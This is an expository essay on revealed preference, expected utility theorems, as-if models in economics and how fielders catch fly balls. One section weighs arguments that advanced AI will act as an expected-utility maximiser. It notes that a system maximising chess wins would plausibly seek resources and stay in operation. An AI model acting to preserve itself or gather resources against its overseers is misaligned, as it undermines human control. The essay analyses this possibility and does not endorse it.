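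Each day she could have bought the other basket and kept a dollar. If she always prefers more fruit to less, Monday's purchase implies that she gets more utility from (1, 2) than from (2, 1), since she could have spent the spare dollar on more fruit. Tuesday's purchase implies the reverse. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can fit both purchases.

An inconsistency can also involve more than two purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the general condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket over every basket that cost no more at the time, and a strict preference over every basket that cost less. The axiom forbids any chain of purchases in which the buyer reveals a preference for each basket over the next, and a strict preference for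 the last over the first. A utility maximiser who prefers more to less cannot produce such a chain, because the first basket would need a higher utility than itself.

Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite record of purchases contains no such chain, then some continuous, strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best the buyer could afford. The proof builds the function. Let *x*ᵗ be the basket bought at prices *p*ᵗ, and write *p*ᵗ·*x* for the cost of a basket *x* at those prices. The record satisfies the axiom exactly when there are numbers *u*ᵗ, and positive numbers λᵗ, such that for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*

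*u*ˢ ≤ *u*ᵗ + λᵗ *p*ᵗ·(*x*ˢ − *x*ᵗ).

Here *u*ᵗ is the utility of the basket bought at *t*, and λᵗ is roughly how much utility another dollar would have added. A computer can easily check whether such numbers exist. If they do, the function that gives each basket *x* the smallest of the values *u*ᵗ + λᵗ *p*ᵗ·(*x* − *x*ᵗ) fits the whole record.

A second buyer has $4 to spend each day. She buys (2, 1) on Monday and (1, 2) on Tuesday. The other basket would have cost her $5 both times, so her choices are consistent. With *u* = 0 and λ = 1 for both purchases, Afriat's construction assigns a basket of *a* apples and *b* pears a utility equal to the smaller of *a* + 2*b* − 4 and 2*a* + *b* − 4. But the function *a* × *b* also fits both purchases, so they are not enough to predict what she will buy on Wednesday, when an apple costs $1, a pear costs $4 and she has $8. She will buy eight apples and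 no pears if she maximises the constructed function, but four apples and one pear if she maximises *a* × *b*.

Even a complete record of a shopper's choices would not reveal how she makes them. If she always spends half her money on apples and half on pears, without comparing baskets, she buys exactly what someone maximising *a* × *b* would buy at all prices and incomes, where *a* and *b* are the quantities of apples and pears.

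Afriat's theorem also depends on the requirement that more fruit is better. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a function that assigns the same number to every basket would fit any record, including the inconsistent buyer's, because every affordable basket would be equally good. Other assumptions can be added without making the test stricter. If a strictly increasing function fits a finite record of this kind, then a concave one does too, so purchases cannot refute the textbook assumption that further fruit adds less and less utility.

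### Utilities and beliefs from choices among gambles

Purchases at fixed prices only rank baskets, while choices among gambles reveal more. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the basic theorem in the 1940s, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, restates it for mathematicians. Suppose a person has preferences among lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known probability. The theorem requires four conditions:

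- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries, if only by being indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, but not when it is large enough.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when the same chance of getting C instead is attached to both.

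If her preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except that we can replace every utility *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, just as we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

If the person who ranks coffee over tea over water only chooses among the drinks themselves, the utilities 9, 2 and 1 fit her choices as well as 3, 2 and 1. But if she is also indifferent between tea and an even chance of coffee or water, the utility of tea must be exactly halfway between the other two. This rules out 9, 2 and 1, which would make the gamble worth 5 and the tea 2. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 remain possible, and so do 30, 20 and 10. Choices among gambles therefore fix the ratios between differences in her utility, but not a zero point or a unit for comparing her enjoyment of coffee with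 anybody else's.

The theorem shows that the function exists, not that the person uses it to choose. It would also apply to a machine that looked up every choice in a huge printed list, as long as the listed choices met the four conditions.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage, Friedman's co-author on insurance and lotteries, derived both probabilities and utilities from choices. His agent chooses among acts, such as a bet that pays $10 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If her preferences among acts obey his postulates, she chooses as if she assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, and took the act with the highest expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique up to the same change of scale as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Neither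 theorem shows what procedure the agent uses to reach her choices.

Consistent choices do not by themselves show what an agent believes. The probabilities inferred from them are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state of the world, and Savage's postulates do not guarantee that. Robert Aumann raised this problem in a 1971 letter to Savage. In his example, a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation may prefer a bet that pays if she survives to one that pays if she dies, even if he considers her survival and death equally likely, because money would mean little to him without her.

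Suppose the man is indifferent between winning any given sum if the operation succeeds and winning the same sum if it fails. Let *x* be the utility of his winnings in the ordinary sense. On one account of his choices, he gives success and failure a probability of 1/2 each, and the winnings are worth *x* to him either way. On another, he gives success a probability of only 1/4 and failure 3/4, but the winnings are worth 2*x* after a success and 2*x*/3 after a failure. Each probability multiplied by its utility gives the same product as before:

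1/4 × 2*x* = 1/2 × *x* and 3/4 × 2*x*/3 = 1/2 × *x*.

Every bet on the operation therefore has the same expected utility on both accounts. An observer can replace a state's probability *p* with any other positive probability *q* if he also multiplies the utilities in that state by *p*/*q*.

Watching the man react to news does not distinguish the two accounts either. If a test result is twice as likely before a success as before a failure, it doubles the weight of success relative to failure on both accounts, and he changes his bets in the same way. A doctor cannot tell from the man's betting alone whether he understands the risk.

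Choices can reveal an agent's beliefs if the observer knows its utilities from another source. Levine gives the example of an agent that picks one of two treatments and is scored only on whether the patient recovers. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and an experimenter sets the probability of each of its two values. If the agent chooses optimally, the probability at which it switches treatments shows how effective it believes each one is. If the observer does not know the goal, the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals, which is a central difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning.

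### Why any behaviour maximises something

The theorems assume a fixed list of possible outcomes. If an observer may describe outcomes however he likes, he can represent anyone as a maximiser. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes a trader who starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. If each outcome consists of a food and an amount of money, and more money is better, no utility function fits these trades. They imply that an apple with three pennies fewer is at least as good as a carrot with two fewer, which is at least as good as a banana with one fewer, which is at least as good as the original apple.

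But an observer can say that the trader prefers a banana at time 1 to an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 to a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 to a carrot at time 3. These preferences don't form a cycle, and the trader got something he preferred for each of the three pennies he spent.

The same construction works for any agent. The outcomes are whole histories, each listing everything that happens and everything the agent does. A function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always acts as it in fact would, and 0 to all others, so whatever the agent does maximises this function. For a driver who always turns right, the function assigns 1 to histories in which the driver always turns right. Even a falling stone maximises a function of this kind, one that assigns 1 to histories in which it falls.

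Such a function has no predictive value, because one has to know the behaviour to write it down. After 100 days at the junction, an observer can assign 1 to "right every day, including day 101" or to "right for 100 days and then left". Both functions fit the record but give different predictions for day 101. The hypothesis that the driver maximises some utility function is true whatever he does next. Evidence can count against it only if the observer restricts the functions, for instance to those that depend only on the amount of fuel and the money left over. The observer cannot get that restriction from the record of choices.

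Sen (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, arguing that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms. In another of his examples, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. Like the guest who avoids the largest apple, she seems inconsistent only to someone who doesn't know she is being polite.

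A menu can also give the chooser information. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses another of Sen's examples, in which someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option changes what the visitor believes about the acquaintance. Tea in a house where people take cocaine is a different outcome from tea in a house presumably free of it, so an observer who lists both as "tea" will wrongly judge the choices inconsistent.

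Bossert and Suzumura try to reconcile Sen's examples of manners with the standard theory. They list the options a norm forbids on each menu, such as the apple when it is the only one left. They then ask whether some preference relation ranks the guest's choice at least as high as every option the norm permits. For a given norm, they find conditions on choices that hold exactly when such a relation exists, and behaviour can still violate those conditions.

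Their method answers Sen only if the observer knows the norm independently of the guest's choices. They place almost no limits on what a norm may forbid, so an observer could invent one that forbids everything on each menu except what the guest took, and any behaviour would then count as consistent. The polite guest's norm is informative because people commonly hold it and it predicts what she will do with the last biscuit.

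### Maximising patterns without maximisers

Even a pattern of behaviour that does restrict the utility function need not come from agents who maximise it. Gary Becker showed this for demand in 1962, in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*. He imagined impulsive buyers who choose at random among the baskets that use up all their money. A buyer with *M* dollars can afford anywhere from none to *M*/*p* units of a good that costs *p*. If every point on the budget line is equally likely, he buys *M*/(2*p*) units on average. With $8 to spend, the buyers average four apples each when an apple costs $1, and two when it costs $2. Demand falls as the price rises, as economists normally expect of rational consumers, because a higher price removes some of the baskets the buyers might have picked.

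On average the random buyers spend half their money on each fruit, so their mean purchases, and not just the slope, match those of someone who maximises *a* × *b*. With $4 each they average (2, 1) on Monday and (1, 2) on Tuesday, just like the consistent buyer. An economist who sees only a large town's total sales could not tell whether its buyers are impulsive or maximisers.

Data on individuals separate the two more easily, though two purchases per person are not enough. With $4 a day, a random buyer violates consistency only if he could have afforded Monday's basket on Tuesday and Tuesday's basket on Monday. A third of each day's budget line is affordable at the other day's prices, so the probability of a violation is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and eight out of nine random buyers will pass the test. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed using Becker's random buyers as a benchmark, because a real person's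 success in a test is poor evidence that she maximises anything if random buyers would nearly always pass it too.

A suitable change in conditions also makes the two towns behave differently. Suppose each town gets two fruit stalls selling identical apples, at $1 and at $2, and people spend $8 on apples. Maximisers buy all their apples at the cheaper stall, while buyers who still choose at random among the ways to spend their money spend half at the more expensive one. Becker's argument supports an as-if model of how total demand responds to ordinary price changes, but he did not think it showed that each household was rational.

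In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder obtained a similar result for trade. They ran double auctions, in which buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and they trade when a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer had a value for every unit, and each seller had a cost. They measured efficiency as the total gain from all deals, as a percentage of the largest possible gain. They compared human traders with computer programs that named prices at random, had no memory and did not learn.

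| Traders | Mean efficiency in five markets |
|---|---|
| Humans | about 98% |
| Random programs that may not trade at a loss | about 99% |
| Random programs without that rule | about 78% |

Human traders and the random programs both captured almost all the available gains, provided the programs could not bid above their value or ask below their cost. In these markets, the auction rules and the ban on losses were enough to produce this result, so an observer who saw only that the market was 99% efficient could not conclude that shrewd traders had competed for profit.

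Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the prices paid by such random traders come close to the competitive price only when the supply and demand curves have certain shapes. In other markets the average price settles well away from the competitive price, and traders need some ability to adjust their offers to reach it. A model of random traders may therefore be accurate about efficiency but wrong about prices. Someone predicting prices after a shift in supply would need to know more about the traders than their past efficiency.

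### Whether advanced AI will maximise expected utility

Some writers on AI have used theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's to predict how highly capable systems will behave. Steve Omohundro suggested an argument of this kind in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Suppose a system prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot. Someone can repeatedly lead it through all three swaps, charging a penny for each, and leave it with the item it started with. On this argument, developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, and a competent system will not let others drain its resources in this way, so it will satisfy the four conditions and behave as if it maximised expected utility. Levine gives a more cautious version, in which competition may over time favour agents that are well modelled as maximisers, even if nobody designed them to be.

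Bales stresses that the conclusion is an as-if claim. He rejects three assumptions that the argument needs: that a system which violates any of the four conditions can be led into a guaranteed loss by a series of trades, that advanced systems will avoid such losses, and that knowing that they are maximisers would help us predict their behaviour.

Continuity is the clearest gap in the argument that violating the axioms leads to guaranteed losses. Suppose a system prefers A to B and B to C, but will not accept any risk of C, however small, for the sake of A. It will then pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 0.01% or one in a billion. None of these payments is a guaranteed loss, because each removes a real risk, though paying the same amount every time may look foolish. Bales suggests that a system that regards some catastrophe as infinitely bad might behave like this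 without being easy to cheat. Anyone who asked it for £100 to prevent an infinite harm would have to persuade it that there was no better use for the money.

Defenders of the argument can accept this objection without giving up the argument. They can drop continuity and use a more general mathematical model, or keep it as a simplifying assumption, an option Bales takes seriously. Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no argument from exploitation supports the completeness condition for AI systems, but Bales suspects that one succeeds for his purpose of modelling their behaviour.

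Bales argues against expecting systems to avoid every such loss, because the benefit may not justify the effort. A weakness in a system's preferences matters only if events or other agents actually turn it into a loss, and someone who wants to cheat the system has other ways to do so, such as lying to it, threatening it or using better knowledge of the stock market. Developers might gain more by teaching it finance than by removing the last inconsistency from its preferences. Perfect consistency over a detailed description of the world is also computationally intractable. Companies face strong competition, yet many let their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If one director ranks X over Y over Z, another Y over Z over X, and a third Z over X over Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

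Bales himself calls some of these reasons for doubt "handwavey", and nobody has measured how much an advanced system would lose or gain by satisfying the conditions. He therefore accepts the weaker claim that the pressure to be competent will push systems some way towards consistency, especially in situations that they often meet and in which others are likely to exploit them. As in the selection argument for firms, an inconsistency may remain if it never puts a system at a disadvantage during its development.

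The objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function is more serious, because it would remain even if the rest of the argument were fixed. If the utility function can be anything, predicting that a system will maximise one rules out no action. Whether a loss is guaranteed also depends on how we describe the outcomes. The trader who ends up with his apple and three pennies fewer is worse off if he cares only about the fruit and money he ends up with, but not if holding a banana and then a carrot for a while was worth three pennies to him. We have to know something about what a system wants before we can tell whether someone has exploited it.

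Bales thinks researchers might be able to justify restrictions on the utility function, perhaps by studying current training methods or by arguing that capable systems will tend to have simple goals. As an example of an informative assumption, he supposes that a system's utility is the number of chess games it wins, with no limit on when, where or how many. Such a system would plausibly try to acquire resources and stay in operation to win more games. But most of this prediction comes from the assumption about the goal. Someone who knew that the system wanted to win as many games as possible and was fairly good at getting what it wanted could make much the same prediction without any theorem about expected utility.

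## Whether a theory of choice needs the procedure

A fielder running to catch a high ball performs, like Friedman's billiard player, as if she had solved some equations. But researchers can film her run, and the film may show how she reached the ball as well as whether she did. Catching is therefore a useful case in economists' argument over whether a theory of choice should describe the decision procedure.

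### Two ways to catch a ball

On one account, the fielder predicts where the ball will land. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes Saxberg's version, in which the fielder perceives the ball's initial speed, direction and angle and internally simulates its flight. She then goes to the predicted place and waits.

The alternative goes back to the physicist Seville Chapman, who in 1968 worked out what a fielder sees. Ignore the air, and suppose that the ball leaves the bat at the fielder's eye height and returns to that height after *T* seconds. If *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, the ball's height after *t* seconds is

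*y* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*).

Let *v* be the ball's horizontal speed. If the fielder stands where the ball will land, its horizontal distance from her is *v*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of the angle at which she looks up is the height divided by this distance:

tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt*/(2*v*).

The remaining time cancels, so the tangent rises at the constant rate *g*/(2*v*). This happens only if she is in the right place. Take a ball that travels at 15 metres per second horizontally and stays up for three seconds, with *g* rounded to 10. It lands 45 metres away, and three fielders who stand still see these tangents:

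| Seconds after launch | 5 m too far forward | At the landing place | 5 m too far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 2.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

If the fielder is too far forward, the tangent rises faster and faster until the ball passes overhead. It rises more slowly and then falls if the fielder is too far back.

Chapman also considered a fielder who runs. If she starts *d* metres behind the landing place and runs in at the constant speed *d*/*T*, her horizontal distance from the ball is (*v* + *d*/*T*)(*T* − *t*). The remaining time cancels again, and the tangent rises at a constant, slightly lower rate. But she could choose this speed in advance only if she knew where and when the ball would land.

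She can do without that knowledge if she adjusts her speed as she goes. When running forward, she speeds up if the tangent's rise is slowing and eases off if it is quickening. When running back, she does the opposite. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, point out that the tangent can rise at any constant rate, even if her speed changes throughout the run. The tangent is the ball's height divided by its distance from her. If it rises steadily from a positive value, it is still positive and finite when the ball comes down to eye level. The height is then zero, so the distance must be zero too, and the ball has reached her. The argument doesn't require the ball to follow a parabola, which matters because air resistance can shorten its flight a great deal. One of the balls in their experiments travelled 36 metres and would have gone about 46 in a vacuum.

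McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers as a machine 45 metres away fired about 50 balls at each of them. The balls came down up to 10 metres in front of or behind the catcher's starting position. The catchers were still running when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. On long runs they accelerated all the way, and on short ones they accelerated and then slowed down, which rules out Chapman's constant speed. But the tangent rose at a nearly constant rate. Its acceleration differed reliably from zero in only three of a sample of 42 successful catches.

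The researchers then raised the launch angle from 45 to 64 degrees, so that the ball took about four seconds instead of three to reach roughly the same place. A fielder who knew where it would come down could have used the extra second to get there early and wait. The fielder in their report instead ran more slowly and arrived with the ball. On another occasion, a fielder started running backwards too late and kept accelerating until the ball passed just out of his reach. Someone following the gaze rule would do this, because the tangent never settled into a steady rise.

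These runs are evidence against a procedure in which the fielder predicts the landing place once, sprints there and waits. Some researchers believe that real fielders do this. Postma, den Otter and Zaal (2014), in *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running*, cite Chodosh and colleagues, who gave the baseball player Willie Mays as an example. But the runs don't rule out a fielder who predicts the landing place and chooses to arrive just in time, as McLeod and Dienes acknowledge, or one who keeps revising her prediction. To separate these procedures from the gaze rule, an experimenter needs ball flights on which the procedures and the rule lead to different runs.

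In 2009, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren had fielders chase fly balls in virtual reality and changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, so that it left the path a real ball would follow. A fielder who relied on a model of normal flight should run to the wrong place, while one who followed the gaze rule should respond to the new motion. The participants were eight baseball and four softball players from Brown University's varsity teams, according to Brown Alumni Magazine's *How to Catch a Fly Ball* (2010). Their runs matched the gaze rule, which Warren took as a challenge to the view that people have a mental model of physical laws.

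Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) changed gravity instead and reached the opposite conclusion in *The predictive outfielder*. In their virtual environment, gravity was normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker. They compared the gaze rule, extended to sideways movement, with a model that repeatedly predicts the landing place from what the fielder sees and an assumed value of gravity. Under normal gravity, the two models imply almost the same paths. When gravity was stronger, the 11 participants curved more on their way forward and less on their way back. The predictive model reproduced this pattern, but the gaze rule did not, even when the researchers let its parameters change with gravity.

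Their evidence is limited because both models fitted the participants' speeds closely, the predictive model accounting for about 98% of the variation and the gaze rule for 94 to 96%. The virtual balls also met no air resistance, landed only three metres from where the participant started and disappeared for the last tenth of the flight, and no participant learned whether they had reached the right place. Fink and his colleagues did not vary gravity, and Aguado and López-Moliner did not bend the ball's path, so neither experiment settles which procedure people use. But both show how to get evidence about a procedure when ordinary catches can't provide it.

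Fielders may also use more than one procedure. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, conclude that fielders do not use the gaze rule to judge whether they can reach a ball. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, modelled a fielder who minimises the costs of the catch while uncertain about the ball's position, and found that runs that seem to follow a rule of thumb can be optimal for such a fielder. "She runs as if she were solving a control problem" may therefore accurately describe someone who only watches how the ball climbs in her view.

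### The case for ignoring the mind

Someone who only wanted to know how many balls a team would catch could ignore most of this. The Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a similar attitude for economics in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, circulated in 2005 and published in 2008. In their view, economic models should describe and predict what people choose, and a person prefers *x* to *y* if and only if she would choose *x* over *y* given the opportunity. Moscati (2021) reports in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* that they treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms. A model built from such preferences contains no claims about the brain or deliberation, so neither brain scans nor records of someone's reasoning can refute it.

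Their targets included Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, who had argued in *Neuroeconomics* (2005) that economists treated the mind as a black box because they couldn't look inside it, and that neuroscience was beginning to make this possible. They thought that automatic and emotional processes drive much of what people do, and that a theory of deliberate maximisers is likely to miss this. Camerer replied to Gul and Pesendorfer in *The Case for Mindful Economics* (2008), arguing that measurements of mental and neural processes can help to predict choices, which is what Gul and Pesendorfer want a theory to do. For example, someone who saves nothing for retirement may care little about the future, or may never have opened the sign-up form. Her choices so far are the same in both cases, but a shorter form will help only in the second.

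Suppose a camera at the junction shows that the driver who always turns right never looks at the price boards. The film is consistent with his record of 100 right turns, and Gul and Pesendorfer are right that it doesn't refute a model of those choices. But an analyst who has seen the film will no longer expect him to turn left on day 101. Gul and Pesendorfer can accept this too, as long as the analyst tests the new forecast against what the driver does. Their definition of preference gives them no reason to dismiss such films, whose value depends on how much they improve forecasts and what they cost.

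The philosopher Don Ross defends Gul and Pesendorfer differently. He takes economics to be mainly about markets, so in his view it has to explain a population's total demand and supply, and can ignore individuals' peculiarities. Becker's impulsive buyers, whose average purchases match those of maximisers, fit this view well. Moscati replies that Ross's view does little to clarify models of individual decisions, which many economists have worked on for the past forty years.

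### Prospect theory and the priority heuristic

Behavioural economists set out to give economics a more realistic psychology. Camerer and Loewenstein wrote in 2004 that the final test of a theory is how well it identifies the real causes of people's behaviour. In *As-If Behavioral Economics* (2010), Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the field fails its own test because its models rely on as-if arguments just as much as the theories they were meant to replace.

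Two choices from a 1979 article by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky show what they mean. The prizes were hypothetical sums in Israeli pounds.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |
| Option B | 3,000 for certain | 25% chance of 3,000 |
| Majority | 80% took B | 65% took A |

No one who maximises expected utility would make both majority choices. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, someone who takes B first must have *u*(3,000) > 0.8*u*(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25*u*(3,000) > 0.2*u*(4,000), so she must take B the second time too.

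Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, can fit both choices. It measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and replaces probabilities with decision weights. With the typical values they estimated, an 80% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.607, a 25% chance 0.291 and a 20% chance 0.261. A gain of 4,000 is worth 1.288 times as much as a gain of 3,000. If we set the value of 3,000 at 1, option A in the first choice is worth 0.607 × 1.288 = 0.782, which is less than the 1 for a certain 3,000. In the second choice, option A is worth 0.261 × 1.288 = 0.336, which is more than the 0.291 for a 25% chance of 3,000.

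Berg and Gigerenzer object that prospect theory is even less plausible than expected utility as a description of what people do in their heads. The chooser still has to multiply and add, but must first distort the probabilities. They make the same complaint about models of fairness and impatience, in which economists add terms to the utility function and still assume that people maximise it. Advocates of all these models can use Friedman's defence, but then they can't also claim that the models are better because they are more realistic.

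A defender of prospect theory can give the same answer that Lehtinen gave for his strategic voters. People may really judge outcomes relative to their current position and respond too weakly to the difference between a 20% and a 25% chance. If so, the formula correctly describes these tendencies, even though it doesn't describe how people calculate.

Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig tried to avoid the arithmetic altogether. In 2006 they proposed the priority heuristic, which they meant as a description of the steps people go through. For gambles over gains, the steps are:

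1. Compare the worst payoffs. If they differ by at least a tenth of the highest payoff on offer, take the gamble whose worst payoff is better.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the worst payoffs. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the gamble whose worst payoff is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher best payoff. If the best payoffs are equal, take the one whose best payoff is more likely.

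In the first choice, the worst payoffs are 0 and 3,000. They differ by more than 400, so the chooser takes B. In the second, both worst payoffs are 0, and their probabilities are 80% and 75%, only five points apart, so she compares the best payoffs and takes A. The heuristic therefore matches the majority's choice in both cases, as prospect theory does, but it does not weight payoffs by probabilities.

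The two theories predict different decisions in some other choices. If we raise the chance of 4,000 in the first choice from 80% to 99%, the worst payoffs are still 0 and 3,000, so someone who follows the heuristic still takes the certain 3,000. With Tversky and Kahneman's values, the 99% chance has a weight of 0.912, which makes the gamble worth 0.912 × 1.288 = 1.174 times as much as the certain 3,000. Someone who chooses in line with prospect theory therefore takes the gamble.

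The heuristic also predicts what people look at. In the first choice, someone who follows it can stop after comparing 0 with 3,000 and doesn't need the 80%. In 2008 Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen tested predictions of this kind. They hid the payoffs and probabilities behind boxes on a computer screen, and each box opened when a participant moved the mouse over it. If people followed the heuristic, they would mostly move between the gambles, comparing their worst payoffs. Participants often moved within a gamble instead, between a payoff and its probability, as they would if they were combining the two.

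This is evidence against the heuristic as a description of how people choose, but only limited evidence for prospect theory. People may look from a payoff to its probability to form a rough impression, without multiplying the two. They also have to read the figures before they can compare them, and the heuristic doesn't describe how they read.

Brandstätter and his colleagues claimed that people follow the steps of the priority heuristic, so mouse movements could contradict them even where people chose as the heuristic implied. Friedman and Savage avoided this risk by claiming only that people choose as if they maximised expected utility. Supporters of the priority heuristic can still make the weaker claim that people choose as if they followed it, but they would then have to rely on its predictions of choices and give up the realism that was supposed to set it apart from prospect theory.

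### Are heuristics as-if models too?

Moscati (2024), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, thinks proponents of these models should accept that they are as-if models, and sees nothing shameful in doing so. Brandstätter and his colleagues exempt some choices from the priority heuristic, such as those in which one gamble has at least twice the expected value of the other. Moscati argues that a person would therefore have to calculate and compare both expected values to know whether to use the heuristic. To apply it, she would then have to compare the difference between the worst payoffs with a tenth of the highest payoff. Psychologists have found that people struggle with easier calculations than these, and introspection does not reveal such steps. Simpler rules, such as always taking the gamble with the better worst payoff, are easier to follow but account for fewer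 of the choices people make.

Moscati regards the reply that the steps are unconscious as a roundabout way of admitting that the model is an as-if model. If nobody can observe the steps by introspection, he argues, the only support for them is that the model fits people's choices, which is also how as-if models are supported. He extends this view to expected utility theory and prospect theory, including versions in which a person ranks the options without calculating. People's rankings often have gaps or cycles, and can change with the way a researcher asks for them.

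Moscati still wants theorists to talk about preferences, beliefs and heuristics, because a false account of the mechanism can help them organise what they know and work out how a change in one component would affect choices. He is willing to call such an account a "story" if someone insists that only a true account can explain anything. He restricts his argument to current decision theory and allows that future work, perhaps in neuroscience, could justify a more realist view.

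The gaze rule looks even worse than the priority heuristic by these standards. Taken literally, it requires the fielder to track the second derivative of a tangent while running. No fielder reports doing this, and few could do it on paper. McLeod and Dienes ask whether people really compute this quantity, and say their data do not show how the nervous system keeps it near zero. Fielders may never compute a tangent, since they would get the same result by letting their gaze rise more and more slowly, in the right proportion, as it gets steeper. So Moscati's argument counts against the formula, which is the researchers' description of the run.

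That argument does not work against the coarser claim that a fielder speeds up or slows down because of changes in how fast the ball climbs in her view. This is a claim about causes, so Fink and his colleagues could test it by changing the ball's flight, without asking fielders what they were thinking. How hard the formula is to calculate has little bearing on whether the claim is true, since a child who can't do long division can learn to catch. Evidence for an unconscious procedure can therefore go beyond a good fit to final outcomes, though new results can also weaken the case for it, as Aguado and López-Moliner's may do for the gaze rule.

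The same caution applies to the predictive model. Aguado and López-Moliner include Earth's gravity in their equations, but they lean towards treating this as a description of the information available to the fielder rather than an inference her visual system makes. The model fitted participants' paths best when it gave Earth's gravity a weight of about 0.19 and the simulated gravity the rest. After the ball had disappeared, participants pressed a button when they thought it would arrive, and their timing suggested a weight nearer a half. The researchers attribute the difference to people relying more on what they already know when they can no longer see the ball. The experiment gives stronger support to the claim that fielders are sensitive to gravity than to any particular account of how they represent it.

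Moscati could reply that running speed is observable behaviour too, so behaviour still supports the gaze rule. That is true, but it makes the line between choices and procedures depend on what we record as a choice. If the choice is whether to go for the catch, a film of the fielder's speed along the way is evidence about her procedure, but if every stride is a choice, the same film is a record of choices. Mouse movements can also be classed either way. So an economist who says that only choices count has not yet said which observations to leave out.

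Moscati may well be right about choices between gambles. Researchers have less evidence about how people make these choices than about how fielders catch balls, and some of what they have counts against the heuristic with the most explicit steps. But this conclusion depends on the evidence for particular models and does not follow from the steps being unconscious or hard to calculate.

### What "preference" names

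The driver who always turns right may do so only out of habit, after a friend's old tip. Thoma would still say that he prefers the right-hand station if he would choose it over the other one, whatever goes on in his mind. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long deliberation, and economists have also applied the theory to rats and pigeons. If "preference" refers only to the pattern of choices, one theory can cover all these cases.

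Thoma also argues that preferences are a poor match for the mental states we use to explain actions. We might say that someone filled her cup because she wanted coffee. Decision theory needs a far more detailed description of what she chose, such as coffee in the morning, on a day when she is not running late, with enough left for her flatmate. She may never have formed an attitude towards anything so specific. Thoma therefore recommends treating preferences as summaries of choices, and using them to infer broader desires like the wish for coffee. Her only concession to psychology is that theorists must describe the options to fit how the chooser sees them.

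The philosopher Daniel Hausman understands a preference as a mental state, a "total comparative evaluation". Someone who prefers *x* to *y* has judged *x* better in light of everything she considers relevant, including her moral commitments. If the driver has never made such a comparison, his right turns do not amount to a preference. Erik Angner objects that economists seldom mean anything so thorough, and in practice treat preferences more like simple desires.

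Whatever one thinks of Hausman's definition, there are good reasons not to identify preferences with choices. Moscati's review collects several:

- Choices also depend on beliefs, so different preferences can lead to the same choices, as with the man who bets on his wife's operation.
- Some preferences in economic models concern things that nobody can choose. In game theory, a player ranks outcomes that depend partly on what the other players do.
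- People make mistakes. Someone who is not paying attention may choose what she likes less.

Dietrich and List also take preferences to be real mental states, but for a more general reason. They think we should accept, at least provisionally, the existence of whatever our best theories are committed to, and theories of choice are committed to preferences and beliefs. Moscati objects that there is no single best theory of choice. Expected utility theory and prospect theory include preferences, but someone who follows the priority heuristic applies a series of rules and needs no preference to guide her. Dietrich and List's principle would therefore commit us either to preferences or to heuristics alone, depending on which respectable theory we started from.

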